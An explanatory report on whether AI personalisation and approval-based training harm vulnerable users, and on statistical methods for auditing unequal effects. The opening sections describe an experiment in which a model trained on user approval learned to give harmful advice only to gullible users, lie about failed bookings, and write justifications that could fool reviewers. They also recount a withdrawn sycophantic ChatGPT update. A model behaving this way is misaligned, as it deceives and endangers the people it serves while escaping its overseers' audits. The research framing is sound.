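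Testing the model on a random sample of its users would help only a little. A sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of the 2%. If it includes two of them and the model gives both dangerous advice, the model has still behaved well with 98% of the sample, and average satisfaction has gone up. To catch selective behaviour, an audit would have to change what the model knows about the user while keeping the request the same.

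The obvious remedies also had problems. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training data into each cycle, where it made up as much as three-quarters of the total. This barely reduced harmful advice in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had another language model remove bad conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, though, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk people out of travelling instead.

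Reading the model's reasoning was not much help. When a model trained with such users as 10% of its users was asked to write out its thinking before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. These justifications might fool a reviewer who looked only at the stated motive.

### Simulated users and real ones

The experiment shows that training on approval can produce a model that singles people out. How likely this is with real users depends on things the experiment could not test.

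A language model generated the feedback. Real users rate few of their conversations, and those who do may not be typical. Someone who relapses after a chatbot's encouragement may come back and give it a thumbs down, or may never come back. Each therapy conversation also ended after a single reply, so the simulated users never found out what the advice led to.

The users' traits were also clearer than those of real people. The researchers wrote gullibility or independence into each user's description in the training data, while real people give mixed signals and may be easy to mislead only some of the time. Williams and colleagues partly answer this objection, since they got the same result when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. But the two kinds of user still had to differ in some way that the model could detect.

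Commercial developers usually combine several training signals, and one that penalises harmful advice could outweigh the approval of a few users. The experiment used a small model from 2024. Training on simulated approval also made larger models of that time behave worse, up to one with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), which is still small by current standards. A more capable model might be better at recognising vulnerable users, or might keep its safety training more reliably, and the experiment can't show which would matter more.

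Evidence from real people supports only part of the mechanism. Williams and colleagues cite work by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led a model to mislead the raters into accepting wrong answers. But a model normally has no information about the professional raters who judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on most of them. Ordinary users reveal a lot about themselves, which makes it possible to single them out.

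### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

OpenAI ran into part of this problem in 2025. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because it had made the model far too agreeable. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

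The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful in general, but concluded that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

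This is good evidence that approval from real users can push a widely used model towards harmful agreement, and that average satisfaction can hide it. It isn't evidence that a model can single out vulnerable users, because the update flattered people in general, which is probably why so many noticed within days. Velez and colleagues recount a similar case from May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The public soon noticed that too. If a chatbot gave dangerous encouragement to one user in fifty, in private conversations about their own lives, the other forty-nine would not see it.

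Some of the conditions for singling out vulnerable people already exist in deployed systems. The models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested gave worse answers to users described as less educated, though nobody intended this. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made its flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened generally.

The chat logs of delusional users that Moore and colleagues studied can't show whether the chatbots singled those users out, because they don't show how the same chatbots would have answered the same messages from someone else. The chatbots may have agreed with everyone and done the most harm where the beliefs were most dangerous. Outsiders who test for selection have to guess which details about a user might change the chatbot's answers. Developers have the feedback they trained on, so they could look directly for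 the kinds of users who rewarded bad advice.

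## Does tailoring influence to each person widen gaps?

An AI system can tailor its influence by helping everyone with a message fitted to each person, or by using data about people to decide who gets help at all. A tailored message might narrow a gap if it gives struggling users something they can act on, or widen it if it works best for people who tell the system a lot about themselves. Experiments with tailored messages have had mixed results, and the three below don't show whether the effects differ between users. Choosing who gets help will widen the gap if the system sends help where it does the most good and the people who are already ahead would gain most.

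### Tailored messages

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 adults talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions. The plain version kept no information about the user between days. The memory version had summaries of the user's earlier conversations. The survey version had a profile of the user that another language model wrote from a long questionnaire about personality, hobbies, health and recent life events.

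People rated the two personalised versions 0.67 and 0.79 SD more personal than the plain one, but felt no closer to them. At the end, everyone listed uses for a paperclip with the help of an AI assistant, and users of the personalised versions accepted no more of its impossible suggestions than users of the plain one did. With all three versions, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the week went on, so repeated use seems to have mattered more than personal data.

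After the first conversation, users of the personalised versions were less willing to act on the advice than users of the plain version, by 0.34 to 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. For the survey version, about half of this difference had disappeared by the fifth day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people find a chatbot intrusive if it seems to know them too soon. That can't explain the result for the memory version, which had no memories to use on the first day. Both personalised versions also had extra instructions on how to personalise, and the researchers acknowledge that these may have caused the difference.

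The main results compare versions of the chatbot, not kinds of user, although the questionnaire covered unemployment, illness and homelessness. A comparison between users would have been weak anyway, because only about 250 participants had a long-term health condition or disability. A trial of this size could reliably have detected a difference between the effect of personalisation on them and on everyone else only if it was at least about half a standard deviation. About two-thirds of the participants had a degree, and the researchers dropped anyone who missed a day, which probably removed many people who struggle to keep up a daily commitment.

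In an older trial, personal reminders did worse than general ones. Ghose, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Empowering Patients Using Smart Mobile Health Platforms*, randomly assigned people with diabetes in Asia to no intervention, a diabetes programme on a computer, or the same programme as a phone app. Some app users also got two text reminders a week, with either general facts about diabetes care or advice from medical staff based on their own records. The analysis covers 1,070 patients.

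Blood sugar fell most with the general messages. Each time the number of days since the start doubled, it fell by 0.32 mmol/L with the app and general messages, 0.28 with the app alone and 0.26 with the app and personal messages. By day 90, the gap between general and personal messages would be about 0.4 mmol/L, compared with an average reading of about 7.2. Patients who got personal messages also walked less, slept less and opened the app less often than the other app users. Six of the seven the researchers interviewed found the messages too frequent, annoying or invasive, and one wanted to avoid "being judged all the time by someone".

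The difference between personal messages and no messages is tiny, so the trial gives better evidence that personalisation failed to help than that it did harm. The ranking is also less certain than it looks, because a fifth of the randomised patients dropped out and the main analysis calculates margins of error by treating the five experimental groups as clusters, which is too few for reliable tests. The app already gave all its users personalised advice, so the trial only shows the effect of adding more. Ghose and colleagues recorded patients' income, age and years with diabetes, but used these only to adjust their estimates. Their "heterogeneous effects" are differences between kinds of message, not between patients.

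Personalisation did better in a four-week study of messages about exercise. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that tries several options and learns which work for people with particular characteristics. Here the options were four motivational techniques, such as stressing the benefits of exercise or comparing users with others. Each day participants answered short questions about themselves, wrote a few words about their situation and rated the message they got from 1 to 5.

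| How the system produced the message | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Random technique, fixed wording | 2.62 |
| Bandit picks the technique, fixed wording | 2.76 |
| Language model picks the technique and writes the message | 3.79 |
| Same, with the user's earlier messages and ratings | 3.89 |
| Bandit picks the technique, language model writes the message | 3.79 |

Matching the technique to the person made no clear difference. After adjustment for mood, stress and time of day, the bandit algorithm with fixed wording scored slightly lower than random choice. Users liked replies that took up what they had just written. But the ratings measure how helpful a message seemed, and nobody knows whether the better-liked messages got anyone to exercise more.

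Hofer and colleagues report no comparison between kinds of user either. Their 54 participants had an average age of 22 and mostly came from a university, and only 28 completed the final questionnaire. But the interviews suggest who might gain. One participant wrote about four different things and enjoyed getting feedback on each, while another complained of a thin reply, saying "I gave this whole message for like nothing". If a language model's replies are only as specific as the user's own description, the same system would give better coaching to fluent, organised people, who are more able and willing to explain their situation.

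The way a bandit algorithm learns could have a similar effect. In this study it pooled all participants' ratings, so someone who answered every day gave it far more data than someone who gave up after a week. A commercial coach that learns this way could become very good at motivating the people who need it least. The study was too small to test this.

### Choosing who gets help

Suppose a city can pay for AI coaching for 100 people. Groups A and B have 100 people each. In group A, 60% would reach their goal without coaching, and coaching raises a person's chance by 10 percentage points. In group B, 30% would reach it without coaching, and coaching adds 4 points.

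| Who gets the places | Extra successes | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Everyone in A | 10 | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Half of each group | 7 | 65% | 32% | 33 points |
| Everyone in B | 4 | 60% | 34% | 26 points |

A system that maximises the number of successes gives every place to group A, and the gap grows from 30 points to 40. Giving the places to B narrows the gap to 26 points but produces four successes instead of ten. Giving them to B is better only if a success in B counts more than 2.5 times as much as one in A.

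A company or city that never discusses this weight still sets one when it allocates places. If it knows these figures and gives every place to A, it is treating a success in B as worth less than 2.5 successes in A. Economists have used the same logic to infer from a programme's selection rule what its managers value.

Doubling the budget produces 14 extra successes, more than any way of sharing out 100 places does. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out that organisations often use predictions to ration scarce help when more resources might serve their goals better. But even with a place for everyone, the gap would be 36 points, because the coach works better for A.

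The rule that maximises successes sometimes favours the people who are behind. In Haryana it would probably have sent the vaccination campaign to the villages furthest behind, but in New York it would have withheld student-aid reminders from many of the students least likely to file.

### Cash transfers in Kenya

In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025; working paper 2022) test this trade-off with data from a Kenyan cash programme for people far poorer than most users of health apps. They conclude that choosing recipients only by poverty was unattractive unless whoever allocated the money had an extremely strong preference for redistribution.

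The charity GiveDirectly, which one of the researchers co-founded, gave about 1,000 dollars each to households with thatched roofs in randomly chosen villages. The researchers had data on 4,749 households, with 16 facts about each, such as its size and whether anyone in it had a job. They trained one forest to predict how poor each household would be without the money, and a causal forest to predict how much the money would help it. They then compared the half of households with the lowest predicted living standards to the half with the largest predicted gains.

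Without the money, the poorer half consumed 45% less per person than the half with the largest gains. But the transfer raised consumption by 64% more in the half with the largest gains than in the poorer half. Household size was by far the best predictor of both consumption without the money and the gain from it. Larger households tended to be better off per person and to gain more in total, perhaps because one member could try a business while others kept the farm going.

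To weigh need against gain, Haushofer and colleagues used a standard formula for the value of having y dollars:

W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy)) / α

The larger α is, the faster the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If α is close to zero, a dollar is worth about the same to everyone. For example, someone with α near zero would accept a sure 50 dollars in place of an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. Someone with α at 0.001, which is about what a laboratory in Nairobi measured, would accept about 49.

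For consumption, the planner would choose the poorer half over the half with the largest gains only if the sure sum fell to 36 dollars, which corresponds to an α of nearly 0.012. At that α, a dollar counts 2.5 times as much for one person as for someone only 75 to 80 dollars richer. Even at an α of 0.015, a planner free to choose any households would give 64% of the transfers to households outside the poorer half.

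Simpler methods hid the trade-off. An ordinary regression selected households that seemed both poor and very responsive. It predicted gains 2.5 times as large as those the forest predicted for its own selection, but the actual gains were 20% lower than for the forest's selection. A company that uses a crude model might therefore believe it can both help the neediest and get the best results.

The finding depends on what counts as a gain. On a survey index of hunger, which covers problems such as skipped meals, the poorer half gained as much as the half with the largest predicted gains. Haushofer and colleagues put less weight on this result because the index is closer to a per-person measure, and every household got the same sum, so each person's share was smaller in large households. The trade-off returned when they looked at a household's total food consumption. The surveys also took place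 9 to 31 months after the transfers began. A family that spent the money quickly on food or medicine would show little gain a year later, even if it had needed the money most.

The result may not apply elsewhere. The researchers mention a study of a cash programme in Niger that found no evidence of a trade-off. Cash also differs from coaching, because a household that gets money always has something to spend, while a coaching app does nothing for people who never open it. The trade-off is therefore probably worse for AI tools, at least where weak self-regulation keeps people from using them.

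### When a small effect means the wrong kind of help

A small gain in group B may mean that the designers built the coach for people like those in group A, rather than that group B's members are hard to help. In Kenya, the households that gained less from the cash included those headed by widows and those with few working-age adults. Haushofer and colleagues warn that choosing recipients by their gains could deepen existing inequalities, and suggest that such households may need longer support or a different kind of help.

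This adds a third option to the choice between A and B. Suppose that a coach with a weekly phone call from a human costs twice as much and raises the chance of success in B by 12 points. The budget for 100 ordinary places would buy 50 of these, which would produce six extra successes in B instead of four. Group B's success rate would reach 36% and the gap would shrink to 24 points. A success in B would have to count only about 1.7 times as much as one in A to justify spending the budget on B.

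Somebody has to build the alternative and show that it works. Until then, "they need something else" can become an excuse for giving group B nothing. A good match on paper may also fail in practice. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool suggesting which employment programme would help each jobseeker most, but largely ignored it.

If every place goes to A, nobody will find out whether a later version of the coach works better for B. Lee, Sundberg and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization*, propose a way for public services to keep learning whether their help works while still favouring people in need. Staff score each applicant's risk, then assign them to a priority queue partly by chance. The service helps people in order of queue priority and, within each queue,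 in order of arrival. Because the queue depends partly on chance, researchers can compare similar applicants who did and did not get help. If application times are related to how people would fare, the design still shows the effect on those who got help only because of their queue.

### Rules for fair assignment

Someone who wants a fair rule has to decide what should be equal. In the city's case, three reasonable definitions lead to three different allocations of the 100 places.

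| What counts as fair | Places for A | Places for B | Extra successes | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of a place | 50 | 50 | 7 | 33 points |
| Equal average gain | 29 | 71 | 5.7 | 30 points |
| Smallest gap afterwards | 0 | 100 | 4 | 26 points |

Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, let the planner choose the definition but restrict the allocations to which it applies. They measure the gain of a group s under a rule π as

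W_s(π) = E[(Y(1) − Y(0)) π(X, S) | S = s]

Here π(X, S) is the chance that the rule gives a place to someone with characteristics X in group S. A rule that gives places to a random half of group A has a W of 0.5 × 10 = 5 points for that group. The method first discards every rule that a planner could change to help one group without hurting the other. It then picks the fairest of the remaining rules by the chosen definition.

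The first step matters because a rule can achieve equality by helping fewer people. If nobody gets a place, both groups gain nothing, so their gains are equal. In a less obvious case, the city has 200 places, enough for everyone, but insists on equal gains. All of B get a place and gain 4 points on average, so only 40 people in A may have one. Sixty places stay empty and six people in A miss their goal as a result, while nobody in B is better off. Viviano and Bradic would fill all 200 places and accept the gap of 36 points.

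Whether it is right to leave places empty depends on the outcome. If the outcome is health, leaving them empty is hard to defend, because a healthier group A usually takes nothing away from B. But in other cases people compete. If a tutor raises the marks of strong students and a university admits a fixed number, their gain pushes weaker students down the list. A rule based only on each group's marks would not account for this.

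Every method still requires a choice of weights. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) examines systems that decide whom to flag for a limited number of interventions. When the limit was tight, as it usually was, the allocation depended mainly on the weights for safety, efficiency and equity. Raising the weight on equity steadily reduced the differences between groups in the share of true cases caught, but also lowered the share caught overall. Raising the number of interventions improved safety roughly in proportion. The study concerns who is at risk, which can differ from who would benefit, but deciding by either one requires the same kind of choice.

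### What the system maximises

Public planners usually say they are trying to improve people's lives. A company may tailor its messages to increase time in the app, sales or subscription renewals, and each of these aims can favour a different message and recipient.

In the diabetes trial, personal messages did worst among the app groups at lowering blood sugar but best at reducing hospital visits and medical spending. An insurer that wants to cut costs would choose them, while a clinic that wants to lower blood sugar would choose general messages. Ghose and colleagues think that personal messages led patients to consult doctors through the app instead of going to hospital, and they report more such consultations in that group. But they also report in the same article that personal messages reduced contact with the app's medical experts, so this explanation is doubtful. The drop in hospital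 visits is good for patients only if they could safely skip those visits.

Suppose a company can send each user one prompt a day, either a reminder to walk or a suggested video. The result for people with strong and weak self-regulation would depend on the company's objective.

| Prompt | Recipient | Extra minutes in the app | Change in the chance of a walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk reminder | Strong self-regulation | 1 | +10 points |
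| Walk reminder | Weak self-regulation | 1 | +4 points |
| Video | Strong self-regulation | 5 | 0 |
| Video | Weak self-regulation | 20 | −5 points |

If the company maximises walks, everyone gets the reminder. Both groups walk more, and the gap grows by 6 points. If it maximises time in the app, everyone gets the video. The strong group walks as much as before, the weak group walks less, and the gap grows by 5 points. Someone who looked only at the gap would prefer the videos, even though they help nobody and harm the weak group. If the company could send only a few prompts, maximising walks would direct them to the strong group, while maximising time in the app would direct them to the weak one. Being singled out is therefore not always an advantage, as shown by the model that learned to give harmful encouragement to a small minority of simulated users.

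Asking users for ratings doesn't fully solve the problem. In the exercise study, users gave the highest ratings to messages that stressed the benefits of exercise and the lowest to messages about the risks of inactivity. A system that learns from ratings will send fewer of the low-rated messages, even to someone who would exercise more if warned bluntly.

A better objective is to help users reach their own goals, but a company can game that too, by suggesting easier goals to those who struggle. Someone who wanted to run five kilometres and settled for a ten-minute walk would count as a success, so the company could report equal success rates for users whose lives had changed by very different amounts.

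## How should an audit test for different effects across groups?

Most studies so far were designed to measure an average effect and compared groups afterwards, so few had enough people or the right measurements to show whether vulnerable users fared differently. An audit can do better if the auditor settles a few questions before seeing any data. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a company's AI companion for adults harms people who were already lonely.

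### Choose the groups and the harm first

The auditor's plan should state who counts as lonely, which outcome counts as harm, when she will measure it and what she will compare it with. For example, she might take people who score in the loneliest fifth on a questionnaire and test whether offering them an AI companion raises their depression scores after three months, compared with similar people on a waiting list.

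Without a plan, an auditor who wants a flattering result can usually find one. Five groups, four outcomes and three follow-up dates make 60 comparisons, and chance alone would make one or two of them look like significant benefits. If she publishes her plan before the trial starts, outsiders can check that she reported the comparison she promised.

The audit plan should cover at least one lasting trait, one circumstance and one passing state, such as weak self-regulation, low income and a recent bereavement. The audit should measure self-regulation directly instead of inferring it from income or education. The auditor can then use a causal forest to search for groups the plan left out, as long as they check any groups they find on held-out data.

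The plan also has to specify whether effects will be compared as odds ratios or in percentage points. A reminder that multiplies everyone's odds of acting by the same factor can produce unequal gains in percentage points, so two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether its effect differs between groups. If the audit reports each group's success rate with and without the system, readers can calculate either measure.

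### Measure vulnerability before people use the system

If the auditor measures loneliness only at the end, a harmful companion can look helpful. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 200 of them lonely with a well-being score of 40 and 800 not lonely with a score of 60. One group uses the companion, which does nothing for the lonely people but makes 100 of the others lonely and lowers their score to 50. At the end, the lonely people in that group average 43.3, compared with 40 in the other group, because the newly lonely people raise the average.

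| Measured at the end | Without the companion | With the companion |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people | 200 people, average 40 | 300 people, average 43.3 |
| Other people | 800 people, average 60 | 700 people, average 60 |
| Everyone | average 56 | average 55 |

The companion helped nobody and harmed 100 people, yet it seems to have raised the well-being of lonely people by 3.3 points and had no effect on everyone else. The harmed people joined the lonely group and raised its average because they were less unhappy than its original members. The four-week ChatGPT trial had a milder form of this problem because it first measured emotional dependence after a week of use.

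Temporary states are harder to test for, because a questionnaire at the start can't identify people who will have a bad week in month two. An audit can ask users each morning how they are doing, then randomly decide whether the system contacts them that day. The auditor can then compare contact with no contact separately for good and bad days. Because users answer first, that day's contact can't affect their answers.

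### Compare the two effects directly

A common mistake is to test each group separately and conclude that the system works for one and not the other because only one result is significant. Suppose a trial of an AI companion includes 1,800 people who aren't lonely and 200 who are, and the estimated improvement in mood is 0.2 SD in both groups. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.29 for the larger group and from −0.08 to 0.48 for the smaller one, so only the larger group's result is significant even though the estimated effects are the same.

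The same mistake can hide a real difference. If the larger group gains 0.15 SD and the smaller one loses 0.15, the separate tests show a significant benefit for most people and "no significant effect" on the lonely. An interaction test compares the two effects with each other:

D = (effect on vulnerable people) − (effect on others)

SE(D) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two effects, which measure how far each estimate is likely to be from the true effect. Here they are about 0.14 and 0.05, which gives D a standard error of 0.15. D is −0.30, just over two standard errors from zero (p = 0.04), so the difference between the groups is statistically significant although the loss in the smaller group is not.

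Auditors usually get the same answer from a regression:

Y = a + bT + cV + dTV

An audit can fit the regression Y = a + bT + cV + dTV, where Y is the outcome, T is 1 for people offered the system and V is 1 for vulnerable people. The effect of the offer is b + d for vulnerable people and b for everyone else, so the audit tests whether d differs from zero. It is usually better to make V a score, such as the result of the loneliness questionnaire, because splitting a score into "high" and "low" at the middle loses about a third of the information.

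An interaction test shows only whether the effects differ between groups. If d is negative, vulnerable people may have gained less than others or ended up worse off, and the auditor has to check b + d, the effect on vulnerable people, to find out which.

### How many people an audit needs

Auditors usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. For this, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 so that four trials in five get there). If half of N people get the system, the standard error of its average effect is 2/√N standard deviations. Detecting an average effect of d therefore takes

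N = (2 × 2.8 / d)²

The standard error of the difference between the effects in two equal groups is twice that of the overall effect, because each group's effect is estimated from half the people and both estimates have error. The 2 in the formula becomes a 4, and the sample has to be four times as large to give the same precision.

| What the audit should detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 0.2 SD | 784 |
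| A difference of 0.2 SD between two equal groups | 3,136 |
| A difference of 0.1 SD between two equal groups | about 12,500 |
| A difference of 0.2 SD when 10% of users are vulnerable | about 8,700 |

Differences between groups are often smaller than the average effect, which makes them even harder to detect. If vulnerable people gain 0.13 SD and others gain twice as much, the average gain is 0.2 SD but the difference is only 0.13. Detecting that difference between two equal groups takes about 7,100 people, nine times as many as detecting the average effect. Few health or tutoring trials are that large.

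An audit needs fewer participants if vulnerable people make up a larger share of its sample than of the system's users. If they make up a tenth of the sample, the audit needs 8,700 people, of whom 870 are vulnerable. If they make up half, it needs only 3,136, but 1,568 of them are vulnerable. The smaller sample therefore exposes almost twice as many vulnerable people to whatever the system does.

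Adjusting for people's starting scores can also reduce the number of people needed, by roughly half if those scores correlate 0.7 with final scores. If a fifth of the sample will drop out, the audit needs to start with 3,920 people instead of 3,136. Trials that randomly assign whole classes or clinics need even more people, because members of the same class or clinic resemble each other.

Most universities can't recruit samples this large, but a company with millions of users could often run such a test in its ordinary product experiments. Identifying which users are vulnerable would be harder for the company.

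### Correct for many comparisons, but not in a way that hides harm

The simplest correction for multiple tests divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so each of ten comparisons must reach 0.005. Holm's method is slightly less strict. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, tests the first against 0.05/10, the next against 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. With ten comparisons, the strictest threshold raises the sample needed to detect a 0.2 SD difference from about 3,100 to about 5,300.

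Corrections for multiple comparisons guard against false alarms, which in an audit usually means protecting the company. A company could exploit this by adding 40 pointless comparisons, so that the one showing harm is no longer statistically significant. An audit should instead name one or two main comparisons, test them at the ordinary significance threshold, and label everything else exploratory.

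If the company has to show that its system is safe for each of ten groups, the audit does not need to correct for multiple tests, because a harmful system can pass only by passing the test for a group it harms. But a harmless system can easily fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing for each group, and the results are independent, it has only an 11% chance of passing for all ten. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many people in every group.

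### Why "no significant harm" is not a pass

An audit that includes 300 vulnerable people, half of whom get the system, has a margin of error of about 0.23 SD. If it finds an effect of zero, the true effect could still be a harm of 0.23 SD, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 41st. A smaller audit would be less likely to find a statistically significant harm, so a company that only has to show "no significant harm" has an incentive to test as few vulnerable people as possible.

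The remedy is to set a margin of tolerable harm beforehand and require the audit to rule out greater harm. Drug regulators use the same idea when a company wants to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. With a margin of 0.1 SD, results for vulnerable users would lead to the following verdicts.

| 95% confidence interval for the effect | Verdict |
|---|---|
| −0.05 to +0.15 | Pass |
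| −0.08 to −0.02 | Pass, but with a small real harm that the company should disclose |
| −0.23 to +0.23 | Undecided, so the company has to test more people |
| −0.30 to −0.12 | Fail |

Now the company has a reason to run a large audit. If the system has no effect on vulnerable people, the audit needs about 3,100 of them to give the system an 80% chance of passing. If it helps them by 0.1 SD, about 780 are enough, because the true effect is twice as far from the margin.

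Someone other than the company should choose the margin. A harm of 0.1 SD may be tolerable if the outcome is satisfaction with one's exercise routine, but hardly if it is depression. The size of the benefit matters too, since people accept side effects from a treatment that they wouldn't accept from a shopping assistant.

A margin set on the average effect doesn't work for rare, severe harms, which a trial will probably miss. Finding them requires reports from users, families and hospitals across the product's whole user base.

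### Count the people who leave

People who get worse may stop using a system and stop answering the auditor's questions. Suppose 200 lonely people get an AI companion and 200 don't. Sixty people drop out of the first group and 20 drop out of the second. Half of those who remain in each group say they feel better, so the companion seems to have made no difference.

If all 60 people who left the companion group got worse and all 20 who left the other group got better, the true improvement rates are 35% with the companion and 55% in the other group, and the companion did serious harm. If the reverse happened, the rates are 65% and 45%, and it helped a lot. The trial's results are therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 20 percentage points to a gain of 20. That range is 40 points wide, the sum of the two dropout rates (30% and 10%), however many people take part.

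Statistical adjustments can narrow the range by assuming that people who left resemble those who stayed with the same age, starting score and so on. But they may have left for a reason nobody recorded, so spending money on finding them is usually better. The auditor can ask people who stop using the app to keep answering one short question, or choose some of the dropouts at random and pay them well for a phone call. She should also analyse the trial by intention to treat.

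Dropout can itself be a result. If vulnerable people leave one version of a system much more often than another, the auditor has evidence that the versions affect them differently, even if those who left can't be reached for follow-up.

### How many people were harmed?

Even a perfect trial can't show exactly how many people a system harmed, because nobody can observe individual effects. For outcomes that are either good or bad, *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the tightest range the data allow, counting people as harmed if they would have done well without the system but do badly with it.

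Suppose 50 in every 100 people do well without a coach and 60 do well with one. The coach may have helped ten people and harmed nobody. But the 40 who do badly with the coach could all be people who would have done well on their own. In that case, ten people do well either way and the coach helped the other 50, which again makes 60 successes. The share harmed is therefore between 0% and 40%, and a larger trial of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range.

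Knowing more about the people narrows the range. If p₀ is a group's success rate without the system and p₁ is its rate with the system, the range for the whole population is as follows.

Lowest possible share harmed = average over groups of max(p₀ − p₁, 0)

Highest possible share harmed = average over groups of min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

Suppose the 100 people are split into two equal groups. With the coach, one group goes from 50% to 80% and the other from 50% to 40%. The overall rate still rises from 50% to 60%.

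| | Without the coach | With the coach | Lowest share harmed | Highest share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Group 2 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 60% | 5% | 35% |

The auditor now knows that the coach harmed at least 5% of people, which the average concealed. This lower limit is more useful than the upper one because it proves harm. It comes entirely from groups whose success rate fell, so an audit that doesn't record the characteristic separating those groups from the rest will report a lower limit of zero. The upper limit mainly shows how much harm the data can't rule out. It isn't an estimate, because it assumes the coach harmed as many people as is arithmetically possible.

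Kallus extends the idea to outcomes on a continuous scale in *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022), focusing on the average effect among the worst-affected tenth of people. If outcomes follow a bell curve and the average gain is 0.2 SD, everyone may gain 0.2 SD. But if each person's outcomes with and without the system correlate at 0.98 instead of 1, the worst-affected tenth lose 0.15 SD on average. A trial would produce the same data in both cases. Kallus shows that the average effect in the tenth of people with the lowest true CATE is an upper limit on the average effect in the tenth who are actually worst affected. In a case study of a hypothetical change to French job-search counselling, a small average benefit came with a loss for a substantial part of the population.

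*Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (Jeong and Namkoong, 2020) offers a practical test for cases where nobody knows which groups matter. The method estimates the worst average effect in any subgroup that makes up at least a chosen share of the sample, then finds the share at which the benefit disappears. An auditor could report, for example, that an AI coach helps, on average, every subgroup containing at least 30% of users, but that smaller subgroups might not benefit. The subgroups can combine several characteristics. In American survey data on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, the estimated effect of enrolment on doctor's visits among Hispanic citizens went in opposite directions depending on whether they had a professional degree.

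This method also needs larger samples to study smaller subgroups. It can search only recorded characteristics, and it can't give reliable results for people missing from the data. Jeong and Namkoong mention that in more than 10,000 cancer trials, less than 5% of participants were non-white.

### Testing the model's answers

Trials take months, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time they finish. Auditors can also test the model directly. They can keep the request the same and change who seems to be asking. Researchers used this method to find worse answers for users who seemed less educated, and an auditor could use it to catch a model that has learned to mislead only some people. Auditors can also keep the answer the same and ask whether it would be safe for a particular person to follow.

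In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They based questions about health and money on themes from Reddit, and recruited people with experience in healthcare or financial advice to describe typical clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A high-vulnerability client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. The models answered without any information about the client. An evaluator then rated each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the client described in the profile.

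For high-vulnerability clients, the average safety rating fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the evaluator saw the client's profile. For low-vulnerability clients, it stayed the same or rose slightly. For example, advice to save hard could be sensible for most people but bad for someone who would have to skip medication to follow it.

In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to the question. With five facts, ratings of the answers to high-vulnerability clients rose to nearly 4, about a point below the ratings given when the profile was ignored. It hardly mattered whether the facts were those that the professionals considered most relevant or those that ordinary users said they would mention, because the two lists largely overlapped. Telling a chatbot a little more about yourself seems to help, but not enough to close the gap.

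The evaluator in both experiments was another AI model, OpenAI's o3, and nobody checked its ratings against those of human experts. Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge this and trust the direction of the result more than its size. But even the direction could partly reflect harsher scoring, because a model that reads about a client's debts, illness and isolation may mark down any answer. To test this, a doctor or financial adviser could write good answers for the same clients, and the audit could check whether the evaluator also gives those answers a 3.

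The test also gave the models only one turn. A good human adviser given the same bare question would probably ask about the client's situation first, and a chatbot that did so might do much better. All three models have since been replaced by more capable ones, but the code and questions are public, so anyone can repeat the test.

### Simulated users

Language models can also play the users, so an auditor can run thousands of conversations without putting anyone at risk. This helps the auditor find behaviour that a model shows only to some users. If a model gives dangerous encouragement to one type of user, and that type makes up 1 in 1,000 of the simulated users, about 3,000 conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one such user.

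Simulated users can show an auditor how a chatbot behaves, but they are much worse at showing how it affects people. A language model playing a lonely man writes what such a man might write, based on its training data, and is probably more articulate and consistent than a real one. It doesn't lose sleep, stop seeing friends or come back at three in the morning because nobody else is awake, so an auditor can't use it to find out whether the chatbot would make a real man lonelier. Google DeepMind's experiments also found that how often a model uses manipulative tactics is a poor guide to how much it sways people.

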